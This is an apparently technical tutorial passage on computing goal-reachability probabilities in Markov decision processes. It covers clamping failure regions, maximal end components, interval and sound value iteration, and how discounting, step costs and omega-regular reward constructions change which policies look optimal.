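These errors come from the reward itself, which gives failed runs credit for the marked states they visited before failing. They don't come from choosing the wrong solution, because the rejecting BSCC had value 0 in all three runs. The figures would fit a state from which runs almost always fail, but first visit marked states about 800 times on average, with the same small chance of failing after each visit. The expected credit from such a state would be 0.444, 0.074 and 0.0079. A discount factor of 0.999 is not close enough to 1 when failed runs collect rewards for that long.

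The researchers then kept 1 − β at 0.00001 and changed the starting values, drawing them at random between 0 and 1 in one run and giving every state the same constant in that range in another. The values again settled, but the four states of the rejecting BSCC ended at a common value above zero. This error spread to the transient states that lead to the BSCC, and further updates did not remove it.

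The researchers report errors of 16.75 for the random start and 3.238 for the constant one. These cannot be errors at the worst state, because every update averages numbers between 0 and 1. The values therefore stay in that range, and none can be wrong by more than 1. The figures may instead be the square root of the sum of squared errors over all 1,040 states, which would make the typical error about 0.5 for the random start and 0.1 for the constant one. Either way, both starts gave much worse values than starting from zero.

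A common way to check a solution is to substitute it into the Bellman equation and compare the two sides. Here they agreed to within 10⁻¹⁵ for all the starts, good and bad. The check cannot detect a wrong constant, because a wrong constant also satisfies the equation.

### Why zero initialisation fails with neural networks

A table has a separate entry for each state, so if the entry for a state in a rejecting BSCC starts at 0, it stays at 0. A neural network calculates all its values from shared parameters, so training that raises the value of one state can also raise the values of others, including states in the rejecting BSCC.

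The researchers trained networks on the same chain, with β = 0.999 and γ = 1, to make the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. They compared three ways of doing so:

- Training on all the states from an ordinary random start.
- Training on all the states from a start where the network's output was about 0 everywhere.
- Training only on the states outside the rejecting BSCC, with 0 substituted whenever the equation needed a value from inside it.

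The average squared difference between the two sides of the equation fell below 10⁻⁵ in all three cases, yet the first two networks settled on wrong, non-zero values in the rejecting BSCC. The network that started near 0 drifted away quickly and then stayed at its new level. The equation holds there whenever the network's four values are equal, whatever that shared value is, so further training does not push them back to 0.

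The third network had distinctly smaller errors. The researchers left the rejecting BSCC out when measuring its accuracy but included it for the other two networks. However, 4 states out of 1,040 can account for only a small part of an average. A bigger limitation is that the experiment used one chain, one task and one type of network, so it shows that the drift can happen but not how often. However, any approximation that shares parameters between states can shift the value of a failure region, and the Bellman equation does not correct the shift.

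Holding the region at 0 is therefore safer than only starting it at 0, but it requires knowing which states belong to the region. In the experiment, the researchers could find these states by graph search because they had the whole chain.

### Which states to clamp

Clamping the failure regions is enough to make the solution unique, but clamping more dead states does no harm. Xuan and Wang (2026) clamp every state from which the current policy has probability 0 of reaching the goal, and they call these states the clamp set. On the one-way road to a certain crash, the clamp set includes both the crash and the points before it. Those points are transient, so the equations would have given them the value 0 anyway.

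Clamping a state that can still reach the goal is a mistake, but it can only make the estimate too low. The solution is still unique, and it gives the probability of reaching the goal before entering any clamped state. If we clamp b at 0 in the worked chain, the value of a falls from 0.625 to 0.3, which is the probability of going straight to the goal. If we instead miss a failure region, the estimate can be wrong in either direction and by any amount.

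All of these results are for a fixed policy. In 2024, Xuan and Wang left open whether convergence from a zero start still holds when the policy changes during learning, because a new policy can create new rejecting BSCCs. In the running example, suppose a learner initializes all its values to 0, evaluates the long route correctly and gives the start state the value 0.98. If the policy then changes to always waiting, the start state becomes a failure region and its equation becomes V(start) = V(start). The old value of 0.98 satisfies this equation, so further updates don't change it, even though the agent now has no chance of reaching the goal.

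## Finding failure regions when the agent chooses its actions

For a fixed policy, clamping the value of every failure region at 0 leaves the Bellman equation with one solution. To find the best policy, we have to solve the Bellman equation with a maximum over actions, and clamping the states that cannot reach the goal may still leave that equation with more than one solution.

In the running example, hold the goal at 1 and the crash at 0. The equation for the value v of the start is then

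v = max(0.98, 0.9, v),

with one entry each for the long route, the short route and waiting. The correct value 0.98 solves it, but so do 0.99, 1 and 17. Only values below 0.98 fail, because the agent can always take the long route. If we start iterating from v = 1, the value never moves, since waiting copies the old value at every update. Clamping the start at 0 would not help either, because the agent can reach the goal from there.

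The error can spread to other states. In *Reachability in MDPs* (2014), Haddad and Monmege describe two states between which an agent can move back and forth forever. The only way out leads to the goal or to failure, with probability 0.5 each. The correct value of both states is 0.5, but 1 also satisfies the equation. A third state leads to the goal with probability 0.2, to this pair with probability 0.5 and to failure with probability 0.3. Its correct value is 0.45, but it rises to 0.7 if the pair is given the value 1. Haddad and Monmege note that a theorem in Baier and Katoen's well-known textbook, *Principles of Model Checking*, is wrong on this point.

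Forejt and colleagues note that the best achievable probabilities are again the least non-negative solution. Linear programming can find it by minimizing the sum of all the values while keeping each state's value at least as high as the expected value of the next state under each of its actions. In the example, the conditions at the start are v ≥ 0.98, v ≥ 0.9 and v ≥ v. The last has no effect, and the smallest value that satisfies the other two is 0.98. This method gives exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues report that models in probabilistic verification are usually too large for it. The alternative is to iterate, which requires preparing the model first.

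### States with no route to the goal

A backward graph search finds all the dead ends, the states whose maximum reachability probability is zero:

1. Start with a set R that contains only the goal.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with a positive probability of leading into R.
3. Repeat step 2 until R stops growing.
4. The states outside R are the dead ends.

Like Tarjan's algorithm, the search uses only the arrows and needs to follow each one only once. On a one-way road to a certain crash, it finds the crash and every point on the road.

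In the running example, the search adds the start in the first round, because the short route can lead straight to the goal. It then works back along the long route and leaves out only the crash. The start is not a dead end, so clamping the dead ends doesn't address waiting there. We also need to find the places where an agent can stay forever but doesn't have to.

### End components

An end component consists of a non-empty set of states T and a set of actions B that satisfy two conditions:

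- An action from B, taken in a state of T, never leads outside T.
- Each state of T can reach every other using only actions from B.

The start and the wait action together satisfy both conditions. The transient states a and b of the worked chain satisfy only the second, because every step from either state has some chance of leaving the pair.

Every end component is a BSCC under some policy. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) defines an end component as a set of states that some policy turns into a closed recurrent class, which is another name for a BSCC. One such policy picks at random among the end component's actions. Conversely, the states of any BSCC in a policy's chain, together with the actions the policy takes there, form an end component. Luca de Alfaro proved more generally that under any policy, including one with memory, the states and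 actions that a run repeats infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) restates this result.

A list of all end components would therefore include every failure region that any policy could create, but could be enormous. If a robot can stay in any of 20 rooms or move directly from any room to any other, every non-empty set of rooms is an end component, and there are more than a million such sets. It is enough to find the maximal end components (MECs), which are those not contained in any larger end component. In this example, the 20 rooms form a single MEC. Two end components that share a state combine into a larger one, so MECs never overlap.

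To find the MECs, we can use Tarjan's algorithm repeatedly, as Palasamudram and colleagues do:

1. Draw the graph of all available actions and find its strongly connected components.
2. Delete every action that has any chance of leaving the component it starts in.
3. Repeat both steps on what remains until a round deletes nothing.

Each component that still has actions is then a MEC. For a and b, the first round finds the component {a, b} and deletes each state's only action, so no MEC remains there. Every round except the last deletes at least one action, so the total work is polynomial in the size of the model.

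### Collapsing a component into one state

Inside an end component, the agent can get to any state with probability 1 before it leaves. It can therefore use whichever exit is best, and all the states have the same maximum probability of reaching the goal. This lets us merge them. The construction in Haddad and Monmege, which builds on de Alfaro's work, goes as follows:

1. Keep the goal as an absorbing state with value 1.
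2. Merge all other MECs that have no exit into one failure state with value 0.
3. Replace each remaining MEC with a single state, adding up the probabilities of transitions that lead into it.
4. Give this new state every action that has a chance of leaving the MEC, and drop the actions that never leave.

An exit action may sometimes lead back into the MEC, but an agent that keeps trying it eventually gets out.

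In the running example, the start state keeps its two routes but loses the wait action, so its equation becomes v = max(0.98, 0.9), which has one solution. In Haddad and Monmege's example, the pair becomes one state with one exit and value 0.5, so the third state has its correct value, 0.45.

After the collapse, the agent can stay forever only at the goal or in the failure state, so every policy reaches one of them with probability 1. The equation then has a unique solution V, the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal. A policy that picks a best action according to V in each state succeeds with probability V, because V solves the fixed-policy equation for that policy and the equation has only one solution. V therefore cannot exceed the highest achievable probability. No action makes the expected next value of V higher than its current value, so the expected value of V never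 rises along a run of an optimal policy. The run ends at value 1 or 0, so V at the start is at least the probability of ending at 1, which is the highest achievable probability.

Palasamudram and colleagues use a variant that keeps the staying actions but fixes their value at 0, or at 1 if the MEC contains a goal state. The equation for the start is then v = max(0.98, 0.9, 0). Only the decision to stay at the start forever is fixed at 0, so the start itself still has value 0.98.

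### Bounds from below and above

Most modern tools solve the equation by value iteration because it handles large models well, according to *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026). If we start with 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the estimates rise towards the correct values even without a collapse, but it is hard to know when to stop iterating.

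As with a fixed policy, stopping once two successive estimates are close does not limit the error. When Forejt and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.001 on their two-procedure task without a reset, iteration stopped after 23 updates with an error of about 0.0015.

The error can be much larger. Haddad and Monmege construct a chain of 21 states with the goal at one end and a failure state at the other. The run starts in the middle state, from which it moves one state left or right with equal probability. From every other state between the ends, it moves one state further out with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the middle. By symmetry, the probability of success is 0.5. But reaching the goal within ten steps requires ten consecutive moves toward it, which has probability 1/1,024. The tenth update therefore raises the estimate for the middle state from 0 to about 0.00098, and with a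 tolerance of 0.001 the iteration stops there. The model checker PRISM returned this number without any warning. A stopping rule based on relative changes still gave only 0.198.

A small change only means the last update made little progress. To measure the remaining error, Haddad and Monmege add a second iteration that starts from 1 everywhere except in the failure state. Both iterations use the same equation, but the first one's values rise while the second one's fall. The correct value always lies between them, so the gap bounds the error. This method is called interval iteration or bounded value iteration. For state a of the worked chain, whose value is 0.625, it gives these bounds.

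| Update | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

After n updates, the lower bound is again the probability of reaching the goal within n steps, and the upper bound is the probability of not having failed by then. The gap between them is the probability that the run is still at a or b. If we stop when the gap is below 2ε and report the midpoint, the error is below ε. On the chain of 21 states, interval iteration took 10,548 updates and returned the bounds 0.4995 and 0.5005.

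The two bounds meet only if no end component keeps them apart. If we don't collapse end components, the lower bound at the start of the running example reaches 0.98 while waiting holds the upper bound at 1, so the gap stays at 0.02. In the small example that Palasamudram and colleagues use, the bounds at the initial state stick at 0.5 and 1. Half of the runs go to two states that lead only to each other. Each state's bounds are computed only from the other's, so they remain at 0 and 1. Once we collapse the pair and give staying the value 0, both bounds at the initial state become 0.5. The backward search would also solve this case, because the two states are dead ends, but it would not help with waiting in the running example.

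### How fast the bounds meet

Haddad and Monmege also prove how many updates are enough after the collapse. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and suppose that under any policy, a run from any state has a path of at most I steps to the goal or the failure state. The run then settles within I steps with probability at least ηᴵ, so every I updates multiply the gap by at most 1 − ηᴵ. The gap falls to ε after about

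I · log ε / log(1 − ηᴵ)

updates. For the chain of 21 states, with I = 10, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, this is about 70,700, nearly seven times the number it actually took.

The number of updates value iteration needs depends more on a model's structure than on its size. In benchmarks by Forejt and colleagues, ordinary value iteration needed 70,681 updates on a consensus protocol with 166,016 states, but only 345 on another model with 1.87 million states.

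*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) introduced a method that often needs fewer updates. It also uses the probability that a run is still unsettled after k steps, but does not assume that such a run could have any value from 0 to 1. Let u be the highest value of any unsettled state, and let s be a state with that value. If a run from s reaches the goal within k steps with probability r and is still unsettled with probability q, then

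u ≤ r + qu, so u ≤ r/(1 − q).

We don't know which state s is, so we take the largest of these ratios over all unsettled states as the upper bound. By the same argument, the smallest ratio is a lower bound on the value of every unsettled state.

In the worked chain, with k = 1, the ratio is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for a and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667 for b. The value of a is 0.3 plus 0.5 times a number between these ratios, so it lies between 0.6 and about 0.633. With k = 2, it lies between 0.625 and 0.63. Interval iteration gives wider bounds of 0.3 and 0.8 after one update.

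*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives an example in which interval iteration needs 682 updates to reach a precision of one in a million, while the newer method needs only one update. The paper extends the method to two-player games, where r and q depend on the players' strategies. The simple ratio is no longer enough because the strategy that gives the best bound is not always the one with the best chance of success within k steps. End components also remain a problem, because an agent that waits has r = 0 and q = 1, which makes the ratio 0/0.

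Rounding can also undermine a guarantee, because a computer might round an upper bound to just below the correct value. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) addresses this by implementing interval iteration in ordinary computer arithmetic and formally proving the implementation correct.

### From correct values to a policy that makes progress

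A greedy policy, which picks any action with the highest value, can fail to reach the goal even when the values are correct. At v = 0.98, waiting in the original MDP has a value of 0.98, the same as the long route, so the policy may wait forever. Kolobov (2013) proves in *Scalable Methods and Expressive Models for Planning Under Uncertainty* that this can happen in a broader class of problems with zero-reward loops.

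The thesis avoids the problem by building the policy backwards from the goal. At each step, we choose a state without an action and give it a greedy action that has a positive probability of leading to the goal or to a state that already has an action. In the running example, the last place on the long route gets its action first, then the place before it, and so on back to the start, which gets the long route. The start never gets the wait action, which leads only back to the start, or the short route, whose value is only 0.9.

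The finished policy achieves the optimal values. Under this policy, every state with a positive optimal value has a path to the goal, so a failure region can contain only states with value 0. The optimal values therefore satisfy the fixed-policy equation with 0 in every failure region, and the policy's success probability is the only such solution.

We can also record the policy during value iteration from below. Forejt and colleagues change a state's recorded action only when an update strictly raises the state's value. In the example, the first update raises the start's value from 0 to 0.9 and records the short route. The start's recorded action then stays the same until update 20, when the value 0.98 reaches the start along the long route and that route is recorded instead. Waiting gives the start only its previous value, so it never causes a strict increase.

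Policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, needs the same rule about ties. Forejt and colleagues demonstrate it on their task with a safe and a risky procedure. Their initial policy waits at the start, would use the safe procedure if it left the start, and stops after a failure.

| Policy | Success from the start | Success once the task is under way | Success from "fail" |
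|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, safe, stop | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Set out, risky, stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set out, safe, reset | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the second policy, setting out and waiting both have a value of 0.5 at the start. If the policy switched to waiting because of this tie, the start would become a failure region again. Each evaluation must also set the values in the new policy's failure regions to 0, so that no value from the previous policy remains there.

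After collapsing the MECs, we can get the policy from the collapsed model. Palasamudram and colleagues choose the best exit of each MEC and direct the agent towards a state where that exit is available. The agent can choose at random among the staying actions until it gets there, because it will reach every state of the MEC with probability 1. This takes longer but does not reduce the chance of success.

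### Eliminating traps during planning

Finding every MEC requires the whole transition graph, which may be too large to store. In planning, where the start state is usually known, Kolobov developed FRET (Find, Revise, Eliminate Traps), which explores only part of the graph. A trap is a set of non-goal states in which the agent can move around forever at zero reward. A permanent trap has no exit, while a transient trap has an exit, but leaving looks worse than staying under the current values.

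FRET starts from optimistic values and repeats two steps:

1. Update the states that greedy policies can reach from the start until their values settle.
2. Use Tarjan's algorithm to find the traps among those states. Remove the permanent traps and the actions that can lead into them, and collapse each transient trap into one state that keeps its exits.

The procedure stops when its second step finds no more traps. In the running example, if every value except the crash's starts at 1, the updates lower the long route's value to 0.98, but waiting keeps the start's value at 1. The greedy policy then waits, which makes the start a transient trap. Collapsing the trap leaves only the two routes, and the start's value falls to 0.98.

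Removing an action because it might lead into a permanent trap makes sense if the agent must reach the goal with certainty. Doing so could remove the best action when the aim is only to maximize the probability of success. For this objective, Kolobov gives every state an extra action that ends the run, with reward 1 at the original goal and 0 anywhere else. A loop of dead ends then always has an exit with value 0, so FRET collapses the loop and assigns it the correct value without deleting the actions that lead there.

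Kolobov compared FRET with value iteration on 15 problems from a 2008 planning competition, in which an agent stacks blocks that may explode. With 2 GB of memory, FRET solved the first six problems and value iteration solved the first four. FRET solved the sixth problem faster than value iteration solved the fourth. Some competition entrants had solved more, but their methods did not guarantee the best possible chance of success.

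## Rewarding the goal, and what discounting does to the objective

The methods so far compute the best chance of success from a known model. An agent that learns by trial and error needs a reward, and the simplest one is 1 when a run first enters the absorbing goal and 0 on every other step.

Every run collects this reward at most once, so the undiscounted expected return is again the reachability probability. Failure needs no separate reward, because a run that crashes, circles a roundabout forever or never leaves the start has return 0.

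*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) calls this an outcome reward and reports that recent work relies on it to train robots and to train language models to reason. Episodes in the paper stop after a fixed number of steps H, so the expected return is the probability of success within H steps. If H is too small, a route that reaches the goal can be worth 0, as the long route in the running example would be with H = 10.

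A drawback of this reward is that it is sparse. A learner gets no signal until it first succeeds, and then has to work out which of its many earlier actions mattered. Tsao and colleagues add a second reward for states and actions that were more common in past successes than in past failures. Their proof that this addition keeps the best policies optimal covers only deterministic transitions, although the method also worked on real robots.

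### When the short route looks better

Most learning algorithms also discount future rewards, so a run that enters the goal on step k has return γᵏ⁻¹ instead of 1. The short route arrives on step 1 and the long route on step 20, so their values are 0.9 and 0.98γ¹⁹.

| Discount factor γ | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.132 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.810 | 0.9 |
| 0.995 | 0.891 | 0.9 |
| 0.996 | 0.908 | 0.9 |
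| 0.999 | 0.962 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

The long route is better only if 0.98γ¹⁹ > 0.9, which means

γ > (0.9/0.98)^(1/19) ≈ 0.9955.

With the common discount factor of 0.99, an optimal learner takes the short route and crashes in 10% of runs instead of 2%. A larger reward at the goal doesn't change this choice. If the reward is 100, the short route has a value of 90 and the longer route has a value of 81.

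The threshold depends on how long the safer route is and how much safer it is. If the safer route took 200 steps instead of 20, γ would have to exceed about 0.9996. If it took 20 steps but succeeded with probability 0.91 instead of 0.98, the threshold would be about 0.9994.

The discounted objective depends on the distribution of arrival times, not just their average. Suppose two routes always succeed. One takes exactly 50 steps, while the other takes 1 step or 99 steps with equal probability. Both average 50 steps, but at γ = 0.99 the first is worth about 0.61 and the second about 0.69, because arriving 49 steps early raises the discounted reward by more than arriving 49 steps late lowers it.

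### Discounting as a chance of vanishing

We can get the same preferences without discounting if, on each step, the run continues with probability γ and otherwise moves to an extra absorbing state with value 0. A run that needs k steps to reach the goal then gets there with probability γᵏ. Palasamudram and colleagues also use γᵏ as the discounted return of a run that reaches its target after k steps. The return used here has one fewer factor of γ because it leaves the first reward undiscounted, but this difference applies to every policy and doesn't change their order.

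Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to replace several discount factors with one. They apply the largest factor, γ₀, everywhere and send the run from each state s, whose original factor is γ(s), to the extra state with probability 1 − γ(s)/γ₀. They also multiply the reward on each surviving transition by γ₀/γ(s) to make up for the runs that go to the extra state on that step.

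The hazard implied by discounting can easily outweigh the real dangers. At γ = 0.99, it would end about 18% of runs on the long route before they arrived, compared with 1% on the short route. That 18% is nine times the share of runs that crash on the long route. An agent facing that hazard would be right to hurry. But if a robot's battery really does die with probability 0.01 on each step, the designer can include that in the transition probabilities and leave the discount factor at 1.

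Discounting does have an advantage, which helps explain why it is so common. The value v of the start now satisfies

v = max(0.98γ¹⁹, 0.9, γv),

so waiting, which multiplies the value by γ, can no longer tie with leaving, and the equation has only one solution without any clamping or collapsing.

### No discounted reward works in every model

Alur and colleagues prove that no reward can repair this for every model, because no translation preserves optimality. A translation is a procedure that takes the states, the actions and the goal, but not the transition probabilities, and returns a reward function and a discount factor below 1. It preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that maximizes the discounted reward also maximizes the chance of reaching the goal.

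The counterexample has four states: a start, a goal, a dead end and a queue. At the start, the agent can either jump or queue. Jumping takes it to the goal with probability p and to the dead end otherwise. Queueing takes it to the queue, where on each step it moves to the goal with probability q and otherwise stays. For any q above 0, queueing reaches the goal with probability 1, so it is better than jumping whenever p is below 1.

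With the goal-only reward, jumping has value p and queueing has value

γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

At γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, queueing is worth about 0.09, so the learner would choose a jump with a 10% chance of success over queueing, which is certain to succeed. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of queueing to 0.91, but the value falls back to 0.09 if q is 0.00001.

The proof for an arbitrary reward compares two settings of the probabilities:

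1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. Jumping always succeeds and queueing never does, so a correct reward must give jumping the higher return, by some margin ε.
2. Find a time t so late that all rewards after it, once discounted, add up to at most ε/2. Such a time exists because the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.
3. Make q positive but so small that the agent is almost certainly still in the queue at time t. The expected return of queueing then exceeds the return of queueing forever by little more than ε/2.
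4. Lower p slightly below 1, so that the return of jumping hardly changes.

Jumping still has the higher return, but it now succeeds with probability p < 1 and queueing succeeds with probability 1.

The problem remains even if the reward has memory. Alur and colleagues state the theorem for reward machines, which are finite-state devices that track the run and set each reward according to their current state. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

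A small change in the transition probabilities changes a policy's discounted value only slightly, but it can make the policy's chance of reaching the goal jump. For example, queueing never succeeds when q = 0 but always succeeds when q = 10⁻⁹. Alur and colleagues use this contrast to also rule out schemes in which the designer may alter the MDP in ways that a simulator can carry out without knowing the probabilities. If each step of the altered MDP uses at most one step of the original, no such scheme can guarantee that nearly optimal policies for the discounted reward are nearly optimal for reachability.

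### A discount factor for one given model

The theorem requires a single reward and discount factor to work for all transition probabilities. For any given finite MDP, the goal-only reward works if γ is close enough to 1.

To see why, let δ be the difference in success probability between the best policies and the next best, counting only policies that always take the same action in the same state. There are finitely many of these, so δ is above 0, unless all of them are equally good and there is nothing to choose. Discounting never raises a policy's value above its success probability. It lowers the value of a run that succeeds on step k by 1 − γᵏ⁻¹, which is at most (k − 1)(1 − γ). Let D be the average of k − 1 under a best policy, counting 0 for runs that fail. That policy still beats every inferior one if

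(1 − γ)D < δ.

In the running example, D = 0.98 × 19 = 18.62 and δ = 0.08, so any γ above 0.9957 is enough. The exact threshold is 0.9955.

Both D and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, name this as one of two obstacles to choosing a γ near 1. The other is that most algorithms for discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. They add that a neural network may not be precise enough to distinguish the best action from others with similar values. The values are always close just above the threshold. At γ = 0.996, the long route's value is only 0.008 higher.

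The designer can instead drop the discount and clamp values, as in the previous two sections. This removes the need to find a threshold, but a person or an algorithm must identify the states and actions to clamp.

### Averaging the reward instead

The average-reward criterion also avoids discounting. If the goal gives a reward of 1 on every step forever and all other states give 0, the average reward is again the probability of reaching the goal, no matter how long that takes. It is 0.98 for the long route, 0.9 for the short route and 0 for waiting.

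Alur and colleagues prove that this translation preserves optimal policies for all transition probabilities. Their two-state reward machine records whether the agent has visited the goal, so it works even if the agent later leaves the goal. In their counterexample, queueing has average reward 1 for every q above 0.

Maximizing average reward can favor the wrong policy when a task never ends, such as returning to a charging station forever. If each visit earns a reward of 1, a policy that visits often can score higher than one that is certain to keep visiting. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare a policy that always visits once every ten steps with one that, with probability 0.5, visits on every step and otherwise never visits. The first always succeeds but has an average reward of only 0.1, while the second succeeds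 half the time and has an average reward of 0.5.

### Turning other tasks into reachability

Many tasks that don't look like reaching a goal become reachability problems once the state includes a record of progress. Suppose a robot must fetch a key and then go to a door. An automaton with three states, "no key", "key" and "done", can track its progress. Pairing each room with each automaton state gives a larger MDP, called the product, in which the task is to reach any state marked "done". The designer can write the task as an LTL formula and have software build the automaton.

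For a task that never ends, the automaton has accepting transitions instead of marked states, and a successful run takes at least one of them infinitely often. An end component of the product that contains such a transition is accepting, because an agent inside it can stay forever and take every action there infinitely often with probability 1. The maximum probability of success therefore equals the maximum probability of reaching an accepting end component. If we know the model, we can find these components by graph search, fix the value of their states at 1, and solve for reachability as before.

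Some tasks need a nondeterministic automaton, whose choices the agent makes as extra actions. For example, to check that a robot eventually stays in a safe zone forever, the agent has to guess when the final stay begins. For some automata, guessing well requires knowledge of the future, so the product of the MDP and the automaton can understate the chance of success. Hahn, Perez and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if this never happens with any MDP, and characterize the class of such automata in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

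### A winning sink

A learner without a model cannot list the accepting end components. The 2018 paper by Hahn and colleagues avoids having to list them by adding one absorbing state, a winning sink, to the product. Whenever the run takes an accepting transition, it goes to the sink with a small probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues. The task is now to reach the sink, so the goal-only reward applies.

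A run that takes m accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵐ. This probability is 1 if the run keeps taking accepting transitions forever and 0 if it never takes one. It is inaccurate for runs that take a few accepting transitions and then fail for good, since they can still reach the sink. The reward with two discount factors gives such runs the same undeserved credit when it leaves unmarked states undiscounted.

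Let a be a policy's true probability of success, and let f be the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles in a BSCC of the product. Hahn and colleagues prove that the probability of reaching the sink lies between a and

a + (1 − ζ)f.

The best policy for reaching the sink is therefore also best for the original task if (1 − ζ)F < δ, where F is the largest value of f over all policies and starting states, and δ is again the gap between the best policies and the next best.

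For example, suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.6 and takes no accepting transitions before it settles. A second policy takes exactly 50 accepting transitions and then always fails. At ζ = 0.98, the second policy reaches the sink with probability 0.64, so it ranks above the first. At ζ = 0.99, that probability falls to 0.39, and the first policy ranks higher. The condition guarantees the right choice for every ζ above 0.988.

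This threshold, like the one for γ, depends on unknown transition probabilities through both F and δ. Alur and colleagues call this the main drawback of the construction and report that in practice users just pick a large default value for ζ.

Every ζ between 0 and 1 works in two cases, one of which is a plain goal. If the only accepting transition is the goal's self-loop, f is 0, and the long and short routes reach the sink with probabilities 0.98 and 0.9 whatever ζ is. The long route's 19 extra steps don't lower its probability, because only accepting transitions can end the run. However, the old threshold returns if a learning algorithm applies its own discount to every step.

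In the other case, some policy can complete the task with probability 1. A policy that might fail permanently has some chance of never reaching the sink, so its value is below 1.

Even then, a small ζ can mislead a learner that works from samples. Hahn and colleagues tested this on a 41-state model with a single choice between two chains. The first chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in permanent failure, while the second has none until it ends in permanent success. They ran Q-learning for 20,000 episodes at each value of ζ. When ζ was small, almost every run on the first chain fell into the sink before reaching the end, and the learner estimated equal values for the two chains. Choosing between them at random gave a success probability of 0.5. As ζ grew, this probability jumped to 1 because the learner could distinguish the chains. Its estimate for the failing chain reached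 the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

### Earlier rewards from the same construction

A ζ near 1 makes the reward rare. At ζ = 0.9999, a successful run takes 10,000 accepting transitions on average before it reaches the sink, so episodes must be very long.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the sink but pay 1 for every accepting transition, including the one that ends the run. Each of these transitions leads to the sink with the same probability, so

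Pr(reach the sink) = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

The two quantities differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all policies the same way. But the total reward of a successful run varies widely. At ζ = 0.99, its average is 100 and its standard deviation is almost as large.

The same paper removes this variation by leaving out the sink and giving a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on. The expected value is the same as before, because ζⁱ is the probability that the run would have avoided the sink i times. The reward is still discounted, but by the number of accepting transitions instead of by time, so taking more steps between them does not reduce it. In a later comparison, *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues, notes the practical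 drawback that the learning software has to support a discount that changes from step to step.

### A translation without a parameter

All these versions still depend on an unknown threshold for ζ. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, prove that average reward needs no such threshold. For every LTL task, they construct a reward machine whose best policies are also best for the task, whatever the transition probabilities are.

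Their example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once shows why the machine needs memory. After its one visit, a successful run stays away from the station forever, just like a run that never goes there. A reward that depends only on the current transition gives both runs the same long-run average. A machine that tracks whether the car has made zero, one, or more than one visit can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

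In the general construction, the machine follows the automaton and gives a reward of 1 per step to runs that settle in an accepting end component. If every step inside such a component earned this reward, a robot that patrols between a corridor and a charging station but can also stand still in the corridor would earn full reward for standing still. Le and colleagues therefore select accepting end components with exactly one action per state, which leaves the patrolling robot no option to stand still, and in the long run reward only runs that settle in one of them. Alur and colleagues had earlier proved that no machine of this kind exists for the task of making some event happen infinitely often, but their theorem applied only to machines whose inputs are state labels, such as "charging station", whereas the new machines take the states and actions themselves as input.

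The learning algorithm of Le and colleagues tackles the average-reward problem by solving a series of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. In the running example, if γ is 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999 and so on, the preferred policy would switch to the long route at the third stage and stay there. The series passes the threshold even if nobody knows its value, and Le and colleagues prove that the policies approach the best possible value. Palasamudram and colleagues object that the discount factors are unrelated to the structure of the MDP, so the proof doesn't establish when the right policy appears. They also point out that the method has no implementation.

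Standard average-reward algorithms avoid the series of discount factors, but according to Kazemi and colleagues, they usually require a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. Their own method relaxes this condition slightly, to allow states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The running example fails even the relaxed condition, because the goal and the crash are both permanent, so the agent can't get from one to the other.

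## Step costs, survival rewards and dead ends

Discounting makes an agent hurry even if the designer did not intend to encourage speed. Some designers encourage it explicitly by giving the agent a penalty at every step. Others give a reward for every step the agent survives, for example to keep a walking robot on its feet. In both cases, these rewards or penalties stop when the episode ends, and the agent counts everything after that as 0. This value is neutral only if the agent would also have received 0 by continuing. Step penalties therefore make it attractive to end the episode early, while survival rewards make it attractive never to end it.

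### Charging for each step

Suppose the agent in the running example receives 1 for reaching the goal and pays c for every step until the run ends, without discounting. The long route is then worth 0.98 − 20c and the short route 0.9 − c. The short route is better if 19c > 0.08, which means

c > 0.08/19 ≈ 0.0042.

Only the ratio of the step cost to the goal reward matters. A reward of 100 for the goal and −1 for each step gives a ratio of 0.01. This seemingly mild incentive to be quick is enough to make a learner take the short route and crash five times as often. With the same step cost, the goal reward has to exceed 237.5 for the long route to be better.

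Below the threshold, the cost is useful. Waiting forever now costs an infinite amount, so it can no longer tie with the long route.

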